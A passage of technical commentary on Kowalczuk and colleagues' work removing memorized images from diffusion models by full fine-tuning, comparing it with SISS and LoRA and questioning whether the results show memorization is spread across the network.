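As an alternative to pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights. They used a pruned model to generate substitutes that resembled each memorized image without copying it. They then trained the full model to produce these substitutes in response to the altered embeddings, and mixed in ordinary images to preserve quality. For 112 images, this took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Afterwards, the standard test recovered 2 percent of the images, and FID improved slightly to 13.6. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the test recovered 6 percent.

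They take this success as further evidence that memorization is spread over the model. But changing every weight also changes any few that might store the images, so success was likely whether memorization is spread out or localized. SISS, an earlier method that also fine-tunes the whole UNet, left 39 percent of the images recoverable. The variety of embeddings used in training may therefore matter more than the number of weights changed. As with the block-level fine-tuning of diffusion transformers, a fair test would train only part of the network on the same material.

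The researchers also tried LoRA, which restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank, but it failed to remove all the images even after 50 rounds of training. They took this as further evidence that memorization is distributed. But LoRA changed layers throughout the network, so its failure is better evidence about the kind of change required than about where to make it.

Even full fine-tuning may leave traces of memorized images. When the researchers doubled the search effort and started from random embeddings, they recovered 29 percent of the supposedly removed images. A search of the same length recovered 8 percent of images that the original model had never memorized.
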